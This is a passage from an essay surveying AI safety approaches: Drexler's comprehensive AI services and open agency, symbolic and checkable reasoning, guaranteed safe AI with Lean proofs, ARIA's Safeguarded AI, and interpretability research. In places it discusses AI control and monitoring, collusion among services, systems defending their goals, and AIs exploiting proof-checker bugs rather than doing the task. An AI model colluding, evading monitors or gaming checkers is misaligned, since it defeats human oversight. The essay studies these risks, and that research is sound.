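| Molecule design | 10,000 candidate structures | Chemists inspect a sample, though they may not learn why the network chose it |
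| Simulation and scoring | The best 50, with predicted effects | Researchers run the service on known drugs and compare its predictions with the records |
| Criticism | Written objections, such as possible liver damage | Researchers decide which candidates to drop |
| Laboratory testing | Measurements from cells, then from animals | Staff repeat experiments, and a committee must approve animal tests |
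| Trial planning | A protocol for testing the drug on volunteers | Regulators approve or reject the protocol |
| Monitoring | Reports of side effects | Regulators can withdraw the drug |

Suppose the criticism service flags liver damage, but no existing service can predict it accurately, so the project orders a new one. Development services collect records of earlier compounds, train a network on most of them, test it on the rest and deliver a frozen version that takes a molecular structure and returns a probability of damage. The collection of services has gained a capability, although none of the older services has changed.

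Drexler wrote about biomedical research partly in response to a scenario by Nate Soares of MIRI, in which someone gives a superintelligent system the goal of curing cancer and the system steals resources or kidnaps people for experiments. In the chain above, no service has the goal of curing anything. The design network can only output molecular structures, and any experiment on people has to appear in a protocol that regulators read. But something still has to decide which service to run next and how to spend the budget. Drexler would have AI systems do much of this management too, with people overseeing them. His critics focus on this part of the model.

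### Known roles, unreadable parts

The services themselves may be black boxes. Drexler calls opacity the norm in deep learning and thinks it would be unwise to count on future systems being transparent. The chemists in the example may never find out why the network proposed candidate 4,017, but they know what data developers trained it on, what input it received, what form its output takes and how the candidate performed in tests. Drexler claims that knowing the services' roles and limits gives people considerable control, even if they can't understand how each service works internally.

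Drexler derives several safety properties from this structure. Engineers can test a frozen component separately and reuse it, knowing that it won't change afterwards. They can also withhold information from a component, which then can't pass it on, however it encodes its messages. For example, if the trial planner never receives patients' names, no other service can get them from it. This limit is as strong as a proof where it applies, because it doesn't depend on what happens inside the component. But it covers only information the component lacks, and Drexler grants that a capable system can infer some of what it wasn't given.

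Separate services also allow independent checks. Several can propose rival designs while others look for faults, and Drexler argues that collusion among them would be fragile and easy to disrupt. Operators can also monitor which services a system uses. A system that organises food production has good reason to use services for preparing and delivering food, but a request for help with making neurotoxins should trigger a warning, even if nobody understands the system's internals.

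Drexler's argument from efficiency is weaker. He argued that optimising a system for one bounded task, while penalising its use of computation, should remove everything the task doesn't need. He expected skills far from a system's task, such as theorem-proving in a vision system, to be "reliably absent". But the same large language model can now translate, prove theorems and interpret images. Developers found it worthwhile to train one model broadly and use it for many tasks, so cost often favoured broad models over narrow ones.

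Drexler doesn't claim that CAIS is safe by default. He says there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, that services could help bad actors, and that combinations of services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

### Whether tasks come apart

AI safety researcher Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler several times before critiquing it in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

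Ngo's main argument is that many complex tasks don't split into separate parts. His example is writing the critique itself, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed from conversations and reading, and to keep revising it as he wrote. He doesn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He accepts that an AGI might have modules, but thinks it would be uncompetitive to require people to specify, or even understand, what each one does, since learned structures already tend to outperform designed ones. He adds that if any useful block of computation counted as a service, the lobes of a human brain could be called services too, and that wouldn't make the brain any safer.

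Drexler answers with the example of human organisations, which accomplish things beyond any individual by dividing the work. Organic chemistry and financial management, for instance, overlap so little day to day that merging them would bring little benefit. He also cites a 2017 mixture-of-experts model whose parts specialised in this way as it learned to translate, but nobody chose the specialisms, so the example supports Ngo's view at least as well. The comparison with organisations also has a weakness, because companies consist of generally intelligent people who notice and deal with tasks that no job description covers.

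Ngo's point seems right for work like essay-writing but weaker for projects like drug development. That process already has written handovers between stages, partly because the law requires them. An AI version could keep these handovers even if nobody could divide the work within each stage any further, so people could still check the protocol before anyone took the drug.

Ngo has two further objections that apply even if tasks can be divided among services. Many services would need the same abilities, so it may be more efficient to build these once, in a single system that can also learn new tasks quickly. And a service that coordinates others on an unfamiliar job would need a broad understanding of the world and might need to make very long plans. It could then be a dangerous agent, with all the other services as its tools. A defender of CAIS can reply that the coordinator would also consist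 of bounded services, such as one that proposes plans and another that estimates their costs. As Ngo anticipated, this leads back to the question of whether separate services can do such work as well as a single system.

### Whether agents would win anyway

The writer Gwern Branwen had already made a more general case in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI only supplies information and leaves the acting to people. Branwen argues that agents will outcompete tools because they can act without waiting for a person and because they learn better. An agent can choose which data to collect and how to use its computing time, so it can concentrate on what it most needs to learn.

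Delay is a drawback in the drug example, because the chain stops whenever a committee has to meet. The blogger Peter McCluskey considered a similar case where people check each part of an AI-run project to cure cancer, and guessed that the checks might delay a cure by hours or months. He hadn't thought of a realistic case where the delay would create a strong incentive to use an agent, but found this one "close enough to be unsettling".

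Drexler concedes that the need for speed will push people to hand over tactical decisions, as in missile defence and high-frequency trading. He thinks quality matters more than speed in strategic decisions, and that an AI able to make excellent decisions could also offer people several excellent options to choose from. Ngo doubts that people would keep choosing. He argues that once a chief executive can't improve on the AI's advice, a company has no reason to employ one, and may end up with a system told to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous.

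People can follow advice almost always and still check it, as drivers do when a navigation app directs them down a closed road. This leaves them with about as much control as a board of directors has over a chief executive, since they could veto a bad plan if they recognised it but would not make the everyday decisions.

The argument about learning is a weaker objection to CAIS, because Drexler's services can include agents, provided they are stable and have bounded tasks. A laboratory service could choose its own experiments within a budget and stop when the money ran out. It would have some of the advantages Branwen describes, though an agent with a wider choice of actions might still learn faster.

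The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who also summarized Drexler's report, expected services to come first because structured approaches tend to be available sooner and to need less computation. But end-to-end training had later beaten such approaches in computer vision and language, so Shah expected a single AGI agent to outperform services at most tasks once someone could build it. Shah also pointed out that safety researchers mostly worry about agents that learn or plan while in use. The advantages of testing a frozen product don't fully carry over to such agents.

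In his report, Drexler asked what it would mean to train one system end-to-end for everything, and which inputs, outputs and measure of error would suit conversation, driving and AI research at once. The question was reasonable in 2019, but developers have since answered much of it with language models. They can express a great many tasks as text, so one network can use the same kind of input and output for all of them. Shah's expectation has held up better here than Drexler's, at least for work that people can put into words.

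### How lumpy services are

Shah's and McCluskey's remarks both appear in a post by the economist Robin Hanson, who takes Drexler's side. Hanson had long argued that innovation rarely comes in big lumps, so one AI project is unlikely to leap suddenly ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson (2019), in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, sees Drexler as making a similar argument about tasks. He calls a service lumpy if it covers so many tasks that splitting it up would be very inefficient. Drexler's critics expect such services and fear what one with the wrong values might do.

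Hanson compares this with the old prediction, by Marx and others, that capitalism would end in a few giant firms. Economists call the underlying question "make versus buy". A firm does better to make something itself if the work needs close coordination with the firm's main decisions, or if a useful contract would be hard to write. Otherwise smaller firms tend to be more efficient, and Hanson says most scholars now don't expect unregulated firms to become huge. He thinks the critics are making the same mistake about AI, along with the beginner's error of overestimating how easy it is to build large software without structure. Current networks may have less visible structure than the programs they replaced, but he calls it a vast exaggeration to infer that much larger systems will have little.

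The make-or-buy test fits the examples quite well. A trial protocol is easy to specify in a contract, but Ngo's evolving impression of Drexler's ideas isn't. However, AI has an economy of scale that firms lack, because a company can't copy its best employee. Training a large model is expensive and copying it is cheap, so there is an incentive to spread the training cost over as many uses as possible. Drexler's 1/*N* calculation also supports this. A few large models can therefore perform most tasks even if the tasks stay separate, as Hanson expects.

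### The model after language models

Four years after the report, Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, reassessed it in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023). Barnett still agreed with many parts of it, but thought it had neglected foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Barnett had understood the report to describe a world in which people train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. The timing partly explains the omission, since OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after the report, as Drexler recalled in July 2023.

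By then, Drexler had proposed a version of his idea that suits such models. *The Open Agency Model* describes an "open agency" made up of roles. People state a goal in a prompt, and generative models produce several different plans. Other models criticise and compare the plans to help people choose one. Agents with narrow tasks then carry it out in small steps, with budgets and schedules, while separate monitors check the results so that people can revise the plan. Drexler thinks this suits long projects such as developing a drug, and that single agents may be fine for narrow tasks such as driving.

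The important change is that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", so one very capable model could fill any or all of the roles. In the drug example, the same language model might write the brief, propose molecules, criticise them and draft the trial protocol, in separate sessions with separate instructions. This largely answers Ngo's point about shared faculties, but it removes most of the protection that came from components lacking knowledge or skills, since the session that proposes molecules now has the same abilities as the others. Operators can still limit what each session receives, what actions it can take and how much it can spend.

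People can also read what passes between the roles. Drexler stresses that a plan has to be in a form other components can act on, so it can't stay hidden in a network's internal numbers. He also stresses that people can reject a badly explained plan. His claim that people will understand the plans comes "with caveats". The checks also depend on the critics differing from the planner. Two copies of one model may overlook the same toxic side effect, which is presumably why Drexler asks for diverse and independent critics.

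Drexler also claims that an open agency would be easy to redirect, because its planners take goals as prompts, whereas an agent might defend its goals against change. One reader's comment on *The Open Agency Model* objects that systems with many parts can defend their goals too, and that corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies can all be notoriously hard to redirect. The reader concludes that people have to analyse particular designs. This seems right, since Drexler's description of the roles doesn't determine how the whole system will respond. davidad's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* sketched an adaptation of Drexler's idea, which his later programme, Safeguarded AI, has largely replaced.

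Drexler has kept the central idea in his recent essays. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on twenty-seven articles he wrote over two years, he states it as "Intelligence is a resource, not an entity". He argues that people can steer even superintelligent capabilities through structured workflows, without autonomous agents that pursue their own agendas.

In *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide to these essays, the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026) takes one of their main themes to be that safety could come more from the design of the whole system than from the alignment of each component. He says Drexler is showing what kinds of AI people could build, not quite predicting or prescribing what they will build. That aim is more modest than that of the 2019 report, which both predicted and prescribed. He also lists questions on which Drexler says little, including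 when people would want agents anyway and what follows from the trend towards very big models that only a few companies can afford. Branwen's and Barnett's objections lead to the same questions.

Cotton-Barratt also asks what would happen to transparency if Drexler is right about "latent space", the numerical form in which networks encode information. People can now at least read a model's chain of thought. If the services in the drug example exchanged lists of numbers instead of briefs and written objections, people would lose several points at which they can inspect the work, or would need another network to translate.

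Readers disagree about how accurate Drexler's 2019 forecast has been. In *Import AI 441*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) credits Drexler with foreseeing that people would first encounter powerful AI as many interacting services rather than as one inscrutable agent. Critics answer that the field has moved towards a few companies with a few very general models. Both can be right, because thousands of services can run on the same model.

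## The view that an AI's reasoning should be explicit and checkable

In Drexler's model, people can read what passes between services, though each service may stay a black box. Other researchers want the reasoning itself to be explicit, for example as rules, a program or a proof, so that a person or a computer can check it. People often group three separate claims under this view. Gary Marcus and François Chollet, an AI researcher who designed a well-known series of reasoning tests, think a general AI needs explicit reasoning to be capable enough. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for many decisions a readable model can be as accurate as an opaque one. David Dalrymple, who also writes as davidad, wants powerful AI to come with mathematical proofs about its effects, even if nobody can read the system itself.

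### Why general ability might need symbols

In the late 1990s, Marcus trained a small network to copy binary numbers, but showed it only even numbers, which end in 0. People who see such examples expect 1111 to produce 1111. The network produced 1110, because the last digit had always been 0 in training and what it had learned about the other digits didn't carry over. A program with the rule "output the input" would copy 1111 correctly, since its variable can stand for any input. Marcus concluded that intelligence requires operations on variables, and has long argued for neurosymbolic systems, which combine such operations with neural networks.

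In 2019, Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. By this definition, a network that has seen millions of examples may be skilled without being intelligent. Chollet expects general AI to search for small programs that explain a new situation, using networks to guide the search.

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI), measures this ability with puzzles. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. No two puzzles share a rule, so programmers can't write the rules in advance, and a few pairs are too little data for ordinary training. People can solve most of the puzzles, and their median attempt takes 2.3 minutes.

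In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger tested how far a system could get without a neural network. Their program, AlexNot, runs an evolutionary search for short programs that reproduce example pairs with few errors. Hand-written pattern detectors, based on ideas such as movement and counting, guide the search. People can read all of AlexNot's reasoning. A variant rediscovered differential equations from sparse, noisy measurements in physics, biology and business.

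AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle at a cost of $0.000035. In the 2025 contest run by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, the third-placed team scored 12.6% on unpublished puzzles at a listed cost of $0.20 each. So a symbolic program could roughly match one of the best contest entries at less than a five-thousandth of the cost.

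Scores rose steeply in 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the unpublished ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and that the winner reached 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a top-ranked system in which several copies of an open language model write and test candidate programs for each puzzle, and another stage then inspects and revises the answers. The third version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, uses small games whose rules and goals the player must discover. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did well on these in September.

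| System | Main method | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Program search with no network | ARC-AGI-2, public puzzles | 13.33% |
| AlexNot plus the 2025 contest winner | Program search and a network | ARC-AGI-2, contest leaderboard | 31.53% |
| Frieder's system | A language model that writes and tests programs | ARC-AGI-2, contest leaderboard | 87.22% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with its own notes | A language model | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private games | 62.7% |
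| GPT-6 Astra, with its hidden reasoning preserved | A language model | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private games | 99.9% |

AlexNot is still far cheaper to run. If Frieder's system used all of its twelve hours on four graphics processors for the contest's 240 puzzles, each puzzle took about 12 processor-minutes on much more expensive hardware. But Frieder's system solves far more of the puzzles. Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. They present AlexNot as a proof of concept and note that combining it with a network worked better than using either alone.

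The most successful systems do use explicit programs, but trained networks write them. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had language models write each game's rules as a program, test it against everything that had happened so far and use it to plan moves. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this method and 13.33% without it. Part of the gain came from replaying low-scoring games at a higher setting and keeping the better result, but the model's weights did not change.

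GPT-6 Astra seems to do something similar unprompted. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it represented each game as a set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this "extraordinarily vindicating" after nearly a decade of campaigning for symbolic world models. He added that nobody outside OpenAI knew how robust the ability was or how the system worked, and that the model appeared harder to monitor than earlier ones.

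This is good evidence that explicit symbols help with unfamiliar problems. It is weaker evidence that people have to build them in, since a language model can learn to write programs from text. Using symbols also doesn't make a system readable. At its highest effort setting, Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 98.6% when the test also preserved reasoning that outsiders can't read. The hidden reasoning may have helped only because it preserved more information, but someone reading only the notes would have missed much of what the model was using.

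Using explicit programs doesn't prevent scores from falling on harder problems either. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) surveyed 82 approaches and found that symbolic, neurosymbolic and neural methods all lost half to two-thirds of their score between the first and second versions of the test. Marcus expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended work in the real world. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six leading models met the research group Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch's own work tasks. That fits Marcus's expectation, but it doesn't show that using more symbolic methods would fix the problem.

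### A plan to learn a readable world model

AlexNot learns a readable program for one small puzzle. Thane Ruthenis wants to do the same for large parts of the world, by finding a way to compress data into a model that people can understand and that has no goals of its own. Researchers could then use the model to make discoveries or design inventions without building an agent.

Ruthenis's main evidence is the human mind. People can't inspect their own neurons, but they can call up concepts such as "cat" or "grammar", understand them and reason with them. They can also immediately imagine a triangular light bulb, although few have ever thought of one, because the mind stores the parts and combines them when needed. Ruthenis hopes that a good enough compression method would store knowledge in the same way. If part of the model were still too dense to follow, people could ask for an explanation,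 then for an explanation of that, until they reached one they could understand. Byrnes, by contrast, expects any powerful learner to produce millions of unnamed patterns.

The plan has no working algorithm yet. One critic said that it seems to need a revolution in program induction, the automatic discovery of programs that explain data, and could not see what advantage it had even over Cyc. Ruthenis replied that big advances often come from applying another field's tools, in this case information theory and research on which concepts different minds are likely to share. The plan is worth trying for that reason, but the argument does little to show that it will work.

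Another critic doubted that human knowledge is as readable as Ruthenis thinks. An experienced scientist often can't explain why one experiment seems more promising than another. The critic guessed, with huge uncertainty, that insisting on readability would set models back about four generations, making a readable model derived from a future GPT-10 about as useful as GPT-6. Ruthenis granted that people have to reverse-engineer their own instincts, but pointed out that everything they consciously know, including all of science and technology, is in the readable part of their knowledge. If the critic's guess is even roughly right, few companies would choose the readable version while their competitors were free to use the unreadable one.

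Other people could also attach goals to a powerful world model, turning it into the kind of agent the plan tries to avoid. Ruthenis acknowledges this risk and would share the sensitive parts only with trusted people.

### Readable models for decisions about people

Rudin's argument concerns accuracy, and most of its evidence comes from much smaller models. In the 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she disputes the common belief that a model has to be complicated to predict well. One of her examples is predicting whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested again within two years. US courts have used COMPAS for such predictions, a secret commercial formula that may draw on more than 130 facts about a person. Rudin and her colleagues instead had a computer search past records for the best short list of rules, and it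 found this one:

1. Aged 18 to 20 and male: predict an arrest.
2. Aged 21 to 23, with two or three earlier offences: predict an arrest.
3. More than three earlier offences: predict an arrest.
4. Anyone else: predict no arrest.

The list was about as accurate as COMPAS. Nobody wrote its rules by hand, so the system is both rule-based and learned.

According to Rudin, such results occur because many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If the best model of some type has an error rate of *e*, the *Rashomon set* contains every model of that type with an error rate of at most *e* + *ε*, where *ε* is a difference too small to matter.

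This set can be large. Suppose the bank has records of 1,000 loans and the best possible model gets 250 of them wrong. Most of these errors are unavoidable, because two people with identical records can behave differently if one loses a job. In another batch of 1,000 loans, chance alone would typically change the number of errors by about 14. A model that makes 255 or 260 errors is therefore about as good in practice, and a vast number of models may do that well. Some might rely mostly on late payments and others on the debt ratio, since the same people often have trouble with both. The more such models there are, the more likely it is that at least one is short enough to read.

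Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr tested this idea on many datasets in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*. When a large share of possible models did nearly as well as the best one, different learning methods, including simple ones, tended to reach similar accuracy. This doesn't guarantee that every dataset has a readable model, and finding the best short rule list can take a very long search.

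Most of the evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age, income or blood pressure. Pictures and text are different, partly because a single pixel means almost nothing, so no short rule about pixels will recognise a finch. They also have less unavoidable error. Chance can make two identical loan records lead to different outcomes, but it can't make two identical photographs show different birds, so it can't explain any extra mistakes a simple model makes on photographs.

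Rudin's group has tried to extend the approach to images. Its 2019 system, ProtoPNet, identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, and displays the matches ("this looks like that"). It was nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. But the comparison takes place inside a network, and other researchers later showed that imperceptible changes to a picture could alter which parts it matched. For general text, nobody has built a readable model that performs nearly as well as a large language model. Many networks with different weights perform about equally well, so the Rashomon set may be huge there too, but it may not contain any readable models.

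Rudin's result is therefore weak evidence about whether a general AI could be readable, but it could affect how people use one. A bank could have an opaque model search for a good rule list, test the list on past loans, and then use only the list to decide who gets a loan.

### Proofs about what an AI will do

Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI" in 2024, which has three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks a proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is true.

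Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse and has to avoid workers. Suppose the specification says that the chance of ever hitting someone must be at most one in a million. In a very simple world model, with a network steering the robot, the distance to the nearest worker grows by a metre with probability 10/11 at each step, and shrinks by a metre with probability 1/11. A proof could then go as follows:

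1. Give a distance of *d* metres a danger score of 10⁻ᵈ. At six metres the score is one millionth, and at zero metres, a collision, it is 1.
2. Each step makes the score either ten times larger or ten times smaller. On average it stays the same, because 1/11 × 10 + 10/11 × 1/10 = 1.
3. If a quantity is never negative and its average never rises, its chance of ever growing a million-fold is at most one in a million. A robot that starts six metres away therefore meets the specification.

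The verifier can check the danger score without information about how it was found. In *Safeguarded AI*, a programme thesis from May 2026, Ammann calls such an object a certificate. Finding a certificate can take an enormous search, but checking it takes much less computation. An untrusted AI can therefore do the searching while people rely only on a small checking program.

In this example, someone still has to show that the probabilities hold for every choice the network might make. They could do this for a small network by calculating with ranges, as with the loan network, but this quickly becomes too hard for larger ones. Ammann describes an alternative in which a monitor watches the main controller, a backup controller takes over when necessary, and the proof covers the combination. In the warehouse, the backup might stop the robot whenever it came too close to someone, and engineers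 might be able to prove that this prevents collisions whatever the network does.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, people can already check the work of an opaque system to a very high standard. A recent example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude, the company's language model, and published it on 20 November 2026. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

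*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking and accepts a step only if the rules allow it. It doesn't matter how the step was found, so nobody had to understand Claude's weights or trust its account of its own reasoning.

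The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks. Experts had already examined the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard library. Dozens of people confirmed that the code compiled, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the statement in Mathlib. Several checking programs by different authors also accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one of these programs took less than 28 minutes.

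The checkers can also contain mistakes. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in the checkers in 2026, and that people began to worry that an AI might exploit one instead of proving what it was asked to prove. Breitner had just created a checker with a formal proof that, assuming standard set theory, it can't accept a false proof, and this checker was one of those that accepted Alpöge's proof.

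Every step of the proof is explicit, but that doesn't make it understandable. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 24 working years to read the original version. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* is a 265-page draft guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems. Its 22 November draft still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not fully prove. Lean had already checked the complete argument, so mathematicians could be sure that the theorem was true well before they could follow the reasons.

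### What someone still has to read

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. An obvious way to write this in Lean is wrong, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of those, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

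A person has to read only about twenty lines for the Riemann hypothesis and the related results in the same release. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. The main statement says that wherever the zeta function equals zero, the real part of the input is ½, apart from certain known exceptions. Two mathematicians noticed that an early version did not exclude the input 1, where the function has no value in ordinary mathematics but Lean assigns it a value. If that value had been zero, the formal statement would have been false because of Lean's convention, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

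Most tasks have no such checker, because success depends on facts outside the formal system. A proof about a molecule's structure can't show that an arthritis tablet is safe, because nobody has an exact description of the human body to reason from. A bank has to wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. The ARC puzzles are partly checkable. A program can confirm that a proposed rule fits all the example pairs, but the rule may still be wrong for the new grid.

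### Who writes the specification, and whether the world model is true

Guaranteed safe AI has more serious versions of the same two difficulties. A warehouse robot can satisfy "never hit a worker" by never moving, so Delgrange's specification also requires it to deliver the package eventually. The robot could meet both conditions and still park in front of a fire exit. People have to anticipate such cases, and they may disagree about which risks are acceptable.

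Ammann wants AI tools that help people draft specifications and that point out edge cases and hidden assumptions. She also wants research on how affected groups can deliberate over acceptable risks and combine their preferences. This approach could work for a warehouse or a power grid, where people can list most of the ways an AI could do harm. A general assistant can do harm in almost any area of life, so its specification might need endless exceptions, as Cyc's rules did.

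The other difficulty is that the proof holds only if the world model is accurate. Delgrange imagines that the robot, after training in the main corridor, discovers a shortcut. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but only because it has no data on the forklifts there. Suppose the forklifts raise the chance that the distance shrinks, which was 1/11 in the simple model above, to 1/5. The probability of a collision from six metres is then (1/4)⁶, or about 1 in 4,100, even though the proof correctly derives one in a million from the world model.

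Designers can allow for some ignorance by requiring the proof to hold for a range of models. If the range included every probability up to 1/5, the verifier could certify only the weaker figure of 1 in 4,100. Delgrange would have the verifier mark the unfamiliar shortcut as uncertified until the robot had collected more data. Ammann would also monitor the system in use and raise an alarm when observations don't fit the model. These precautions are sensible, but the range may leave out the true model, and an alarm may come too late. Andrew Dickson argued in the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs about the physical world can therefore give only estimates, and that the most worrying threats from AI involve systems far too complex to model. I see no good reply to this yet, at least for biology and human behaviour, but an estimate with stated assumptions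 can still be more useful than an informal promise.

### Safeguarded AI after its change of course

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, in areas such as energy and supply chains. He hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its proposals.

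In late 2025 the programme dropped its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for the team to tools for modelling and proof. By May 2026, Ammann also thought it less likely that countries would agree on a gatekeeper in time, and the programme turned to making society more resilient.

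Ammann now directs the programme and Dalrymple advises it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists total backing of £59 million, of which £22 million goes to eight cybersecurity projects. These projects test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use, including code on millions of Android devices and systems for containing AI agents. Some earlier work on physical systems continues. For example, one team interviewed more than 80 people in the biopharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of how it works.

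Cybersecurity suits the method because a program's behaviour is much easier to describe exactly than a warehouse or a patient. In an earlier US military research programme, formally proven software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including when it ran on a manned helicopter. Such proofs used to take so much labour that they rarely covered large systems, but AI may change that. The current programme, however, has moved away from its original aim of putting powerful AI behind a gatekeeper. Most of its new projects would use AI to make other systems safer, and they could succeed even if nobody ever proves much about the AI itself.

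## The view that trained networks can be made readable

Byrnes, Drexler and Dalrymple plan for a future in which nobody can read what a large trained network has learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability hope to make such plans unnecessary. If the research succeeds, developers could train a powerful network and then read it, so they would no longer have to choose between power and readability.

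Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* explains that researchers know exactly what calculation each neuron performs, but not why those calculations together produce the behaviour people see. The difficulty is finding units large enough to mean something and small enough to describe.

### Neurons, features and superposition

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Every layer adds to this list in two stages. First, an attention stage adds information from earlier tokens. Then thousands of neurons each calculate a single number from the list, called the neuron's *activation*. Each neuron multiplies its own fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the token's list. A neuron's contribution therefore always lies along the same line, and only its size and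 sign change.

A *feature* is a pattern that the network represents, such as "this text is about ships". A *circuit* is a group of connected parts that together carry out some step of the computation. If each neuron stood for one feature, people could label the neurons and trace the circuits through the weights. Early researchers found neurons like this, but they also found *polysemantic* ones, which respond to things that seem unrelated. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

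The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more features than neurons stores each feature as a combination of neurons. For example, two neurons can hold three features if the network gives each feature its own pair of activations:

- feature A: (1, 0)
- feature B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature C: (−0.5, −0.87)

To test for a feature, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's pair, adds the results and replaces a negative sum with zero. If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0), and the tests correctly give 1 for A and 0 for B and C. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the tests for A and B each give about 0.5 instead of 1. This arrangement works well as long as the features rarely occur together.

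It also makes the neurons hard to read. The first neuron takes part in all three features, even if they have nothing in common. Rotating all three pairs by the same angle would work just as well, so the particular mixture in each neuron arose by chance during training.

Researchers who accepted this explanation stopped studying neurons directly and turned to *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations as a sum of a few features from a very long list. Researchers then try to interpret those features, although the sum only approximates the original activations.

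### The case that the evidence was misread

Nick Cammarata helped find the original evidence for superposition. In October 2026, by then at the start-up Goodfire, he argued in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and much of the field had misread that evidence. He claims that people can study a network's own neurons without untangling them first.

Cammarata starts with the old examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with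 the right structure.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features, which engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were interpretable, but 99–100% of those in the retrained version were easy to interpret, although the network's size and training data were the same. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under the superposition hypothesis, a smaller network should squeeze more unrelated features into each neuron, but Cammarata found that the neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts instead. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had several neurons for particular kinds.

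In language models, a neuron can do one job when its activation is positive and another when it is negative, so Cammarata counts the two separately and calls them the neuron's *poles*. In the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Researchers had reported far worse results in 2023. In an Anthropic study of a small model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

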